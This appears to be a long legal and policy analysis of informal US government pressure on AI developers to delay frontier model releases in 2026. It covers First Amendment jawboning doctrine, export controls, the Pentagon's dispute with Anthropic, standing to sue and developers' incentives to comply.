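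Cruz does not oppose all federal rules on AI. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, a Reuters interview with Warner from earlier that month, names him among the supporters of a separate bipartisan bill. Warner called that bill well-intentioned but said much of it concerned reports after an incident, which he considered too late. Such reports require no waiting period, so they do not delay a launch, but they also give hospitals no time to prepare.

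### The American AI Security Act: silence permits release, but an answer may not

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed Executive Order 14409 in June as a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review compulsory.

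Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as a single extension, which would cap the review at 60 days.

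Under the bill, a developer may release its model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. But if the NSA does finish, release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations, MeriTalk reports. Those recommendations would then be conditions, which would give the NSA a veto. The deadline protects developers from delay, but not from excessive demands made on time.

In the hospital example, the NSA extends its review and reports on day 58. It recommends that the model refuse all requests about the dispensing program. The developer can do this in a few days and launch soon after day 60. If the NSA instead recommends giving the model only to security teams until every hospital has repaired its software, the launch date depends on the slowest hospital. The reported terms do not limit what the NSA may recommend, so the delay may last longer than the 60-day limit on the review.

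The default may also encourage hasty recommendations. An official who is only halfway through testing a model on day 59 can either let the release proceed or recommend broad restrictions, and would probably recommend restrictions for fear of later blame. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the official could instead publish a warning that testing was incomplete. The developer would have to respond publicly but could still launch.

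Gottheimer said his bill "isn't about stopping AI", and the time limits support that claim. They would also give developers some certainty. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was much shorter than a 60-day review, but it began without a fixed end date. A developer might prefer a longer wait that it can plan around, although officials could still ask informally for more time despite a statutory deadline, as the merger agencies do.

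The bill could delay releases more than it first appears, because the review would apply again after "substantial modifications" and developers often improve their models every few months. If each improvement counted as substantial, a company that updated a model every 60 days could have a version under review almost all the time. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Without them, officials would gain further influence over release dates by deciding which changes count as substantial.

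Warner's September bill and the American AI Security Act will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority over the subject.

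## When an official's request counts as coercion in law

Even with a statutory deadline, an official could telephone a developer and ask for more time. American courts limit such requests mainly through the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not coerce it into suppressing speech. Anyone who used this rule to challenge an informal veto over a model's release would have to show that the request was coercive, that releasing the model is a form of speech, and that a court can hear the case.

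### From booksellers to insurers

In the 1950s, many Americans blamed youth crime on comics, crime magazines and films. The Supreme Court had made such material hard to ban, so police and prosecutors turned to informal methods, according to *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026). They sent booksellers lists of unsuitable titles, sometimes with a warning of prosecution and sometimes with only an opinion and a request to cooperate. Almost all the booksellers complied. Some judges saw no violation of free speech, because a bookseller could still refuse and defend himself in court if charged. In July 2026, a White House official made a similar argument about GPT-5.6, saying that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

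The Supreme Court took a different view in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to educate the public about books and magazines that might be obscene or unsuitable for minors. The commission told distributors that it had found certain titles objectionable and had sent the list to local police. It also reminded the distributors of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then checked what the distributors had done.

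The commission could not ban books, but the Court held that the commission's notices amounted to a "system of informal censorship" and violated the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may still consult a distributor if they genuinely want to help it obey the law.

The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers. In 2017 her department began investigating an insurance programme endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, because the programme allegedly broke New York law by covering intentional crimes with firearms. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told one insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to insurers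 and banks advising them to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. Several companies cut their ties with it.

The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticise the NRA as forcefully as she liked, but she could not use state power to punish or suppress its advocacy. The Court gave particular weight to her direct authority to investigate the insurers, fine them and refer them for prosecution. It also treated offers of leniency, like threats, as potentially coercive.

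An official can therefore misuse a lawful power by using it as leverage to suppress speech. An export official, for example, may be entitled to grant or refuse a developer's licence applications, but not to hint that they will go faster if the developer holds back a model whose answers the administration dislikes.

### The four factors

To separate persuasion from coercion, several appeals courts consider four factors:

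- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company;
- whether the company perceived the communication as a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court called these factors helpful but did not make them a rigid test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that they are only guideposts, and that courts should focus on whether the communication, read in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech.

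If a health official with no power over AI developers writes that hospitals need ten more days for repairs and asks whether the company would consider launching on day 40, that is persuasion. Suppose instead that the official who handles the company's export licences makes the same request and adds that he will remember who cooperated. This official has authority over the company and has hinted at consequences.

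### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Axios, citing an unnamed source, reported that two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 24 June. A court would probably consider the request and the conversation together, because *Vullo* requires courts to read communications in context.

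The press accounts paraphrase what officials told OpenAI, and they differ on both the tone and the request itself. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reports that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing it without prior approval. Axios reports that the government asked OpenAI to start with a small group, while Cybersecurity Dive reports that it asked OpenAI not to release the models publicly.

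Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" that led to many changes, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". This is evidence of persuasion rather than coercion, but he was speaking about officials whose cooperation he would need for his next model. A court would want to see the messages and any notes of the call with Lutnick.

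Authority is easier to assess. The two White House offices do not license AI models, and Executive Order 14409 did not give them the power to. But Lutnick's department enforces export controls and had used them against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke with Altman.

The department may have lacked the legal power to do so. The export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a customer who sends a question to a hosted model sees only its answer, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the Commerce Department's probable theory a "considerable stretch". Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because existing law did not clearly cover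 it. A developer about to launch a model cannot wait for a court to settle the point, so this factor points towards coercion even if the department's power was doubtful.

The public facts show that OpenAI was reluctant, but not that it felt threatened. Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. Axios' source said that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before the directive against Anthropic. There is no public evidence of what OpenAI's executives expected to happen if they refused. The company could supply that evidence itself if it sued, but a customer who sued would have to get it from OpenAI.

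None of these accounts reports that an official mentioned a penalty. The argument for an implied threat depends on what had just happened to Anthropic. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the company lost the use of its best products under the export control only after it refused the administration's request to fix a vulnerability or withdraw its model. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the order's promise not to require preclearance "means nothing" if models released without it can suddenly face severe restrictions.

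Some evidence also weighs against an implied threat. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If OpenAI believed this, it had less reason to fear the same treatment. The directive against Anthropic also followed a specific report about one model's safeguards, and nobody has reported an equivalent finding about GPT-5.6.

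On these facts, a complaint of coercion might well survive the early stage of a lawsuit, when the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Its main support would be Lutnick's authority and the recent example of Anthropic. Winning at trial would be much harder without proof of what Lutnick said and why OpenAI agreed.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

Proving coercion would not be enough to win a First Amendment claim if releasing a model is more like selling a car than publishing a book. The law on that question is unsettled.

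The best precedent for developers is probably *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption software on his website, but export rules required a licence. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also makes a computer do things. A court considers the code's function later, when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting the code. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) relies on *Junger* on behalf of a company that publishes designs for printable guns.

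A developer that publishes weights could argue that it is sharing research for others to study and build on. The developer of a hosted model could point out that its customers receive words, and that the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Export law gives some support to this view. Harvard Law Review explains that the rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and that sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials". Both exemptions reflect the value of free access to information. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over its loss of Fable 5, has argued that the model and its answers are informational materials.

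The government's best precedent is a more recent case about the gun designs. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not alleged enough about its files for the court to tell which kind they were.

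Model weights look functional by that standard. Nobody writes them by hand or reads them for meaning, and people obtain them mainly to run the model. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is also disputed. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The gun case still offers developers some encouragement. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. A developer could argue that its model expresses the choices its staff made about how it should discuss politics, religion or medicine.

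That argument is weakest for the GPT-5.6 abilities that worried officials. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. OpenAI could likewise persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech and still lose, since officials were concerned about the model's ability to break into computers.

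The Supreme Court may clarify when code counts as speech. Defense Distributed has asked it to resolve the conflict between the Sixth and Third Circuits, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026. As of 2 December, the Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), listed no decision on whether to hear the case. Even a ruling for the company might not settle whether model weights count as speech, because people can read a design file far more easily than a set of weights.

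### Security requests that target no viewpoint

Rhode Island's commission disliked certain books, and Vullo disliked the NRA's advocacy. An official who asks for a release to be delayed until hospitals finish their repairs is not objecting to the model's output on subjects such as guns or religion. The government could argue that such a request does not punish or suppress speech in the sense of *Vullo*, even if the official pressed hard.

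First Amendment protection is much easier to argue for when officials object to a model's opinions. In 2025, chatbot makers came under pressure over answers critical of President Trump. Two First Amendment experts said in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) that the companies were on solid legal ground because of *Vullo*.

If releasing a model is speech, a neutral purpose would not be enough to make a government restraint on it lawful. In 1971, the government cited national security to try to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a film censorship board must decide within a short, fixed time and go to court promptly if it wants to ban a film. The process of approving OpenAI's customers one by one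 had no published deadline and no provision for going to court.

The government could answer that *Freedman* concerned officials who judged the content of films. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for a system of permits for events in city parks that took no account of content, but it did require adequate standards to guide the officials who issued the permits. No standards for choosing GPT-5.6's first customers were public.

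Officials may also cite security when they have another motive. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Trump administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive had publicly defended those limits. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

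Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security. But she concluded from officials' statements and actions that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* cautions that the government may appeal. In a separate case, another court had refused to suspend the same designation, citing deference to military decisions during a conflict with Iran.

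Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's criticism, so it does not establish that releasing a model is speech. But it gives a developer another argument if officials ask for a delay soon after the developer has criticised them. Hegseth's public comments could help Anthropic make that argument about the June export directive, which he celebrated as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. OpenAI has no comparable public evidence. The known explanation for the GPT-5.6 request is that the model had abilities similar to Mythos's.

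### When pressure may serve the public

Legal scholars disagree about how much informal pressure officials should be allowed to use. In *Against Jawboning* (2015), law professor Derek Bambauer opposed the practice, which he defined as enforcement "through informal channels, where the underlying authority is in doubt" (quoted in Lakier). He argued that internet companies are especially vulnerable to such pressure and that officials use it to get results they might not be able to obtain by law. His proposed remedies included legal limits and more transparency. He also thought informal pressure becomes less legitimate the more tightly the Constitution restricts the government's power in a field.

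Lakier, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, thinks some government pressure is good for democracy. A few large companies control much of public debate, and voters have little influence over them. Elected officials can get these companies to consider widely shared concerns by criticising them in public. Warnings from national security experts can help publishers decide what to print, and police can help a bookseller avoid prosecution by explaining the legal risk of a particular title.

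But Lakier reads *Vullo* as an absolute ban on officials using threats or favours to get round the First Amendment, however small they are and whether or not they work. Some lower courts had looked only for threats strong enough to "overwhelm" a company. She argues that this misses most real cases, because companies often give in to much weaker pressure.

The two approaches suggest different conclusions about GPT-5.6. Bambauer's definition fits the request well, since neither OpenAI nor the administration cited a law that let officials choose the company's customers. Lakier would ask whether officials were evading a constitutional limit. If releasing a model is not speech, there was no First Amendment limit to evade, and the request resembles the security warnings that she considers useful. But the resemblance is imperfect, because an editor who hears a warning still decides whether to publish,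 while OpenAI reportedly had to wait for the government to clear each customer.

Bambauer's approach is more useful to people who want officials to have visibility without a veto. Their main complaint is that officials take control of a release without legal authority, which applies whether or not a model is speech. But the First Amendment gives courts no general power to stop officials from exceeding their authority, so a developer with only this complaint needs another legal basis to sue.

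### The difficulty of getting into court

A customer who loses access to a model faces the obstacle of standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires an injury that the plaintiff can trace to the defendant and that a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials, alleging that they had coerced platforms into removing posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

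The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun removing them before many of their contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs had to connect particular removals to particular officials. They also wanted a court order against future pressure, which required them to show that they were likely to suffer the same harm again. Lakier notes that platforms often turned down the government's requests, which makes it harder to assume that a request caused any given removal.

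A business shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview could more easily connect its exclusion to the government, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. The government could reply that OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, given what the model could do. The business would have a harder time proving that it risked being shut out again. The preview ended after 13 days, long before a court was likely to rule, so the business would have to show that officials would probably restrict a later model it wanted to use.

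*Murthy* also requires anyone suing as a recipient of information to have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A company with a contract for early access might qualify, but someone who only hoped to try the model probably would not.

A formal order removes much of the doubt about whether the government caused a company's action. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion's complaint over Fable 5 said Anthropic "took no independent action" and only complied with the government's command. Legion asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued on 23 June, which left little for a judge to stop.

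Developers and customers could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. They would not have to prove that a model is speech, but they can usually challenge only a "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences.

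An informal request will usually fail this test because the company remains legally free to refuse. The White House's denial that it had approved the release would help the government. A plaintiff could reply that nobody could use GPT-5.6 during the preview without the government's approval, and that this amounted to a decision. But the plaintiff would first have to prove that officials did approve customers. The Act also covers only agencies, and a White House office that merely advises the president may not count as one.

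Even formal export orders are hard to challenge this way, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Act. Plaintiffs must argue instead that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution.

Suing officials for money is harder still. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because a federal statute allows such suits against state officials. That statute generally does not cover federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to create an equivalent remedy against them for retaliation over speech. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo could not be held liable for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

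Many customers will never know that they have a complaint. If a developer plans to launch on day 30 and an official persuades it to wait until day 44, the developer may announce only day 44.

The developer does know about the request and has the best evidence of what officials said, but it will often prefer to comply. Lakier compares two pressure campaigns that show when companies resist. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, sent radio stations a list of 22 songs that it thought promoted drugs. Stations across the country stopped playing them, since dropping a few songs did them little harm and losing a licence could ruin them. In 1962 President Kennedy pressed steel companies to hold down prices, but they raised them again within a year because low prices hurt their whole business.

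A short delay to an AI model is a bigger loss than dropping 22 songs and a smaller one than selling steel too cheaply for years. Anthropic sued when the government tried to cut it off from federal business, and it won about six months later. But it chose to negotiate over the export directive, and had both models back in 18 days. OpenAI had even less to gain from a lawsuit over GPT-5.6, because the delay would almost certainly have ended before a court could rule on it.

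## Why a developer complies with a request it may refuse

A developer may be confident of its legal right to refuse officials and still do what they ask, because a refusal could bring a punishment that costs more than the delay. It complies when:

cost of the delay < added probability of a sanction × cost of the sanction

The added probability is the chance that officials impose the sanction if the developer refuses, minus the chance that they impose it if the developer complies.

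In a hypothetical case, a two-week delay would cost the developer $100 million, and a forced withdrawal of the model would cost $900 million. Complying is cheaper if refusal adds more than about 11 percentage points to the chance of withdrawal (100/900). A developer that puts that chance at 5% if it waits and 20% if it launches would wait, because launching adds $135 million of expected loss. If launching raised the chance only to 12%, it would add $63 million, and the developer would launch.

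A developer may comply even when no sanction is mentioned, because it judges the risk of refusing by what officials can do and what they have done to others. After the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported growing concern among developers and their customers that the government would intervene. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that the head of Legion, which sued over losing Fable 5, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI.

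A request with no end date can delay a release longer than one with a fixed date. Suppose officials in the example ask for two weeks three times in a row. Each time, the developer waits because the delay costs $100 million, which is less than the $135 million of risk from refusing. It ends up losing $300 million, although it would have refused a single request for six weeks.

The chance of winning in court reduces the harm a developer expects from a sanction only if the ruling would come in time to save the business at stake. The developer may also have its own reasons to wait, such as not wanting its model to help someone attack a hospital, so a delay after a request doesn't prove that the government pressured it.

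### Export controls

The government can use export controls to take a model off the market quickly. Just Security, a legal website, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these "is-informed" letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department's letter to Anthropic reportedly relied on a section of the Act about emerging and foundational technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

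Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so officials can restrict one developer's model while a rival's stays on sale. They can also withdraw the letter as quickly as they sent it, which makes it useful in bargaining.

The Act covers exports, so in principle it gives officials no control over sales to American customers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by methods such as serial numbers. That weakness made the sanction on Anthropic harsher, because the company could not tell foreign users from American ones, so an order about foreigners stopped all its sales of the two models.

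The department's legal theory is doubtful. As Harvard Law Review points out, it is also hard to reconcile with the department's past position that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Even so, HSF Kramer told clients that negotiating, as Anthropic did, may bring faster and better results than suing. If more companies take such advice, courts will examine the theory less often.

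### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a large customer, and it can tell its contractors which products to avoid. The clearest public case of a developer suffering for refusing officials concerned the military's use of Claude, not the release of a model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He said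 he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. President Trump's order against Claude and Hegseth's designation followed the next day. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic could have taken the sanction seriously and still refused, because it believed that giving up the restrictions would defeat the purpose for which its founders had set it up. The government later argued that it would have feared sabotage even if Anthropic had accepted its terms, and Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting would not have spared the company. A company that will be punished either way has no reason to comply, because refusing does not add to its risk.

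Hegseth's formal designation relied on two statutes. One, section 3252 of the military code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. It gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

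The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Hegseth had announced much more than either statute allowed. In court, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude in other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But customers had to react before the department's lawyers narrowed his claim. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the FDA.

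Anthropic told the court that, by its own forecast, the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was sceptical of the claimed damage to Anthropic's reputation and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

### Two rulings on two statutes

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She based her August ruling on both free speech and the statute, finding that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

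Anthropic has so far lost its challenge to the designation under the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, and the judges called the financial risk to the company "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

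Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He held that it does not matter under the 2018 Act whether the company has good motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

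On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

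The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

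The Pentagon has a serious argument for dropping a supplier it cannot rely on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

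The majority's reading of the 2018 Act matters to other developers because all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could use the same argument against any of them if a model refused a task it wanted done. Its leverage depends on how much defence business the developer has, and a company with few military customers would lose little. The loss may extend somewhat beyond defence work, since National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely rather than work out which uses are part of a federal contract.

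### The Defense Production Act, and whether officials can order vetting

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, went through the main parts of the Defense Production Act in May and concluded that the executive lacks authority to make developers submit models for vetting:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees.
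- Title VII lets the government gather information from industry, for example by inspecting a company's books and property, and allows certain voluntary agreements between companies.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act comes closest to a power to vet models. Ball and Frazier argue that Congress meant it to help administer the rest of the Act and to find weak points in supply chains, so forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit its purpose well. President Biden used the Act to require test results, but his successor revoked the order, so the question remains unsettled. Ball and Frazier also considered the president's emergency economic powers and the Communications Act of 1934, and thought courts would probably reject the readings needed to support a review system. They left some room for doubt because the administration had not explained its legal reasoning.

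Ball and Frazier's argument is about the power to order vetting, but officials who request it need only some power to hurt the developer if it refuses. Ball and Frazier did not consider one such power, export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

Hegseth did not carry out his threat, which would probably have relied on Title I. Title I is better suited to obtaining a product than to keeping it from others. It could still delay a release indirectly if government orders took computing power that the developer needed to serve the public.

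As an alternative to mandatory vetting, Ball and Frazier proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before general release. They expected developers to agree partly to avoid blame if they skipped testing and cyberattacks followed. Another incentive was that a voluntary system was the one most likely to keep a compulsory one "off the table". This incentive works like a sanction, because refusing could lead to regulation. But blame for an attack would come from customers and the public, so a developer that delays release to avoid it is not giving in to officials.

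### Selective investigation

An investigation can hurt a company even if it ends without a penalty. Staff have to collect documents, lawyers have to answer questions, and customers may worry about the outcome. The FTC can demand records from a wide range of businesses, but if a company resists, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Courts sometimes intervene when an agency's motive is clear enough. In August 2025 a federal judge halted an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Companies usually struggle to prove such a motive, because agencies cannot investigate everyone and rarely have to explain whom they left alone. The press accounts of the GPT-5.6 request do not mention a threatened investigation, so this kind of pressure is possible for frontier releases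 but has no known example.

### What regulators did before AI

Lars Noah's *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997) describes this kind of bargaining as arm-twisting, in which an agency threatens to impose a sanction or withhold a benefit to get "voluntary" agreement to something it could not order directly. For example, the FDA generally cannot order a company to recall a drug, but companies usually agree when it asks, because it can warn the public or ask a court to seize the product.

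Noah worried that agencies could use such methods to go beyond the powers Congress gave them. Regulated companies need the agency's goodwill, so they seldom sue, and judges seldom get to decide whether the agency has exceeded those powers.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) expects pre-release vetting of AI to create the same opportunity. Officials might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where regulators began withholding approval under what had started as a registration system. Like Ball and Frazier, he favours voluntary testing by CAISI. He wrote before June 2026, when officials asked OpenAI to limit its release even though it had taken part in voluntary testing.

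Tim Wu, another law professor, defended informal threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that they are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and nobody yet understands a new technology or business model well. A formal rule made at that stage may prove wrong and be slow to undo, while an agency can simply drop a threat. Wu found threats much harder to justify in mature industries.

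Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions well, and his argument is the best available defence of the informal requests of 2026. But a threat can replace a rule only if the company can tell which conduct would be punished, and OpenAI had no published standard to go by. The case for improvising also weakens as officials gain experience.

Bank supervision shows how long this kind of pressure can last. Examiners inspect banks regularly, their ratings affect whether a bank may expand, and confidentiality rules generally stop banks from revealing what examiners tell them. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that handled payments for businesses the department considered likely to commit fraud. Payday lenders complained that regulators were pressing banks to drop lawful customers.

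In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, asked some of them to pause activities involving cryptocurrency. Its inspector general found in October 2023 that the agency had not set a deadline for responding to the banks or explained what would end its review. The developer in the hospital example faced the same uncertainty after the official's phone call.

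Regulators have since limited one of the grounds for such pressure. In 2025 the main federal bank regulators said their examiners would stop considering "reputational risk", the danger that bad publicity about a customer will damage the bank. Vullo had cited this risk in her letters about the NRA. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a rule that would also forbid the two agencies to press banks to close accounts because of a customer's political views or lawful but unpopular business. But examiners would keep their power over banks, and one who dislikes a customer might still cite weak checks against money laundering.

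### Whether pressure makes developers say less

Informal pressure, like a formal veto, can lead developers to tell officials less or to tell them later. Suppose a detailed report adds 30 percentage points to the chance that officials will ask for a delay, and the developer expects to comply at a cost of $100 million. The report then has an expected cost of $30 million. Unless the developer gains at least that much from officials' help and goodwill, it would do better to send only what the law requires. It might also postpone a worrying test until after launch, so nobody would know the result before the release.

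This incentive may be stronger if the officials who receive the information work closely with those who can impose sanctions. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the letter to Anthropic rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model may therefore be supplying evidence for a future restriction.

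A developer also has reasons to comply. Officials may punish it more severely if they later discover a danger it hid, and they may be less likely to act in alarm if they know the company well. Ball and Frazier warn that developers may stop cooperating if the agencies leak what they learn.

The claim that pressure reduces candour in AI is so far an argument without direct evidence, and Anthropic's publicly known behaviour points the other way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave Mythos to outsiders in April, weeks after the Pentagon had designated the company a risk. After the June directive, Anthropic promised the government more early access.

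That record does not refute the argument either. Anthropic may have shared more because it feared another sanction, and a record of briefings does not show what a company left out of them. In the Pentagon case, 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's actions threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. They predicted an effect on open discussion but did not show that a company had withheld a test result. Comparing what developers told officials, and how early, before and after June 2026 would provide better evidence, but neither the companies nor the government has published those messages.

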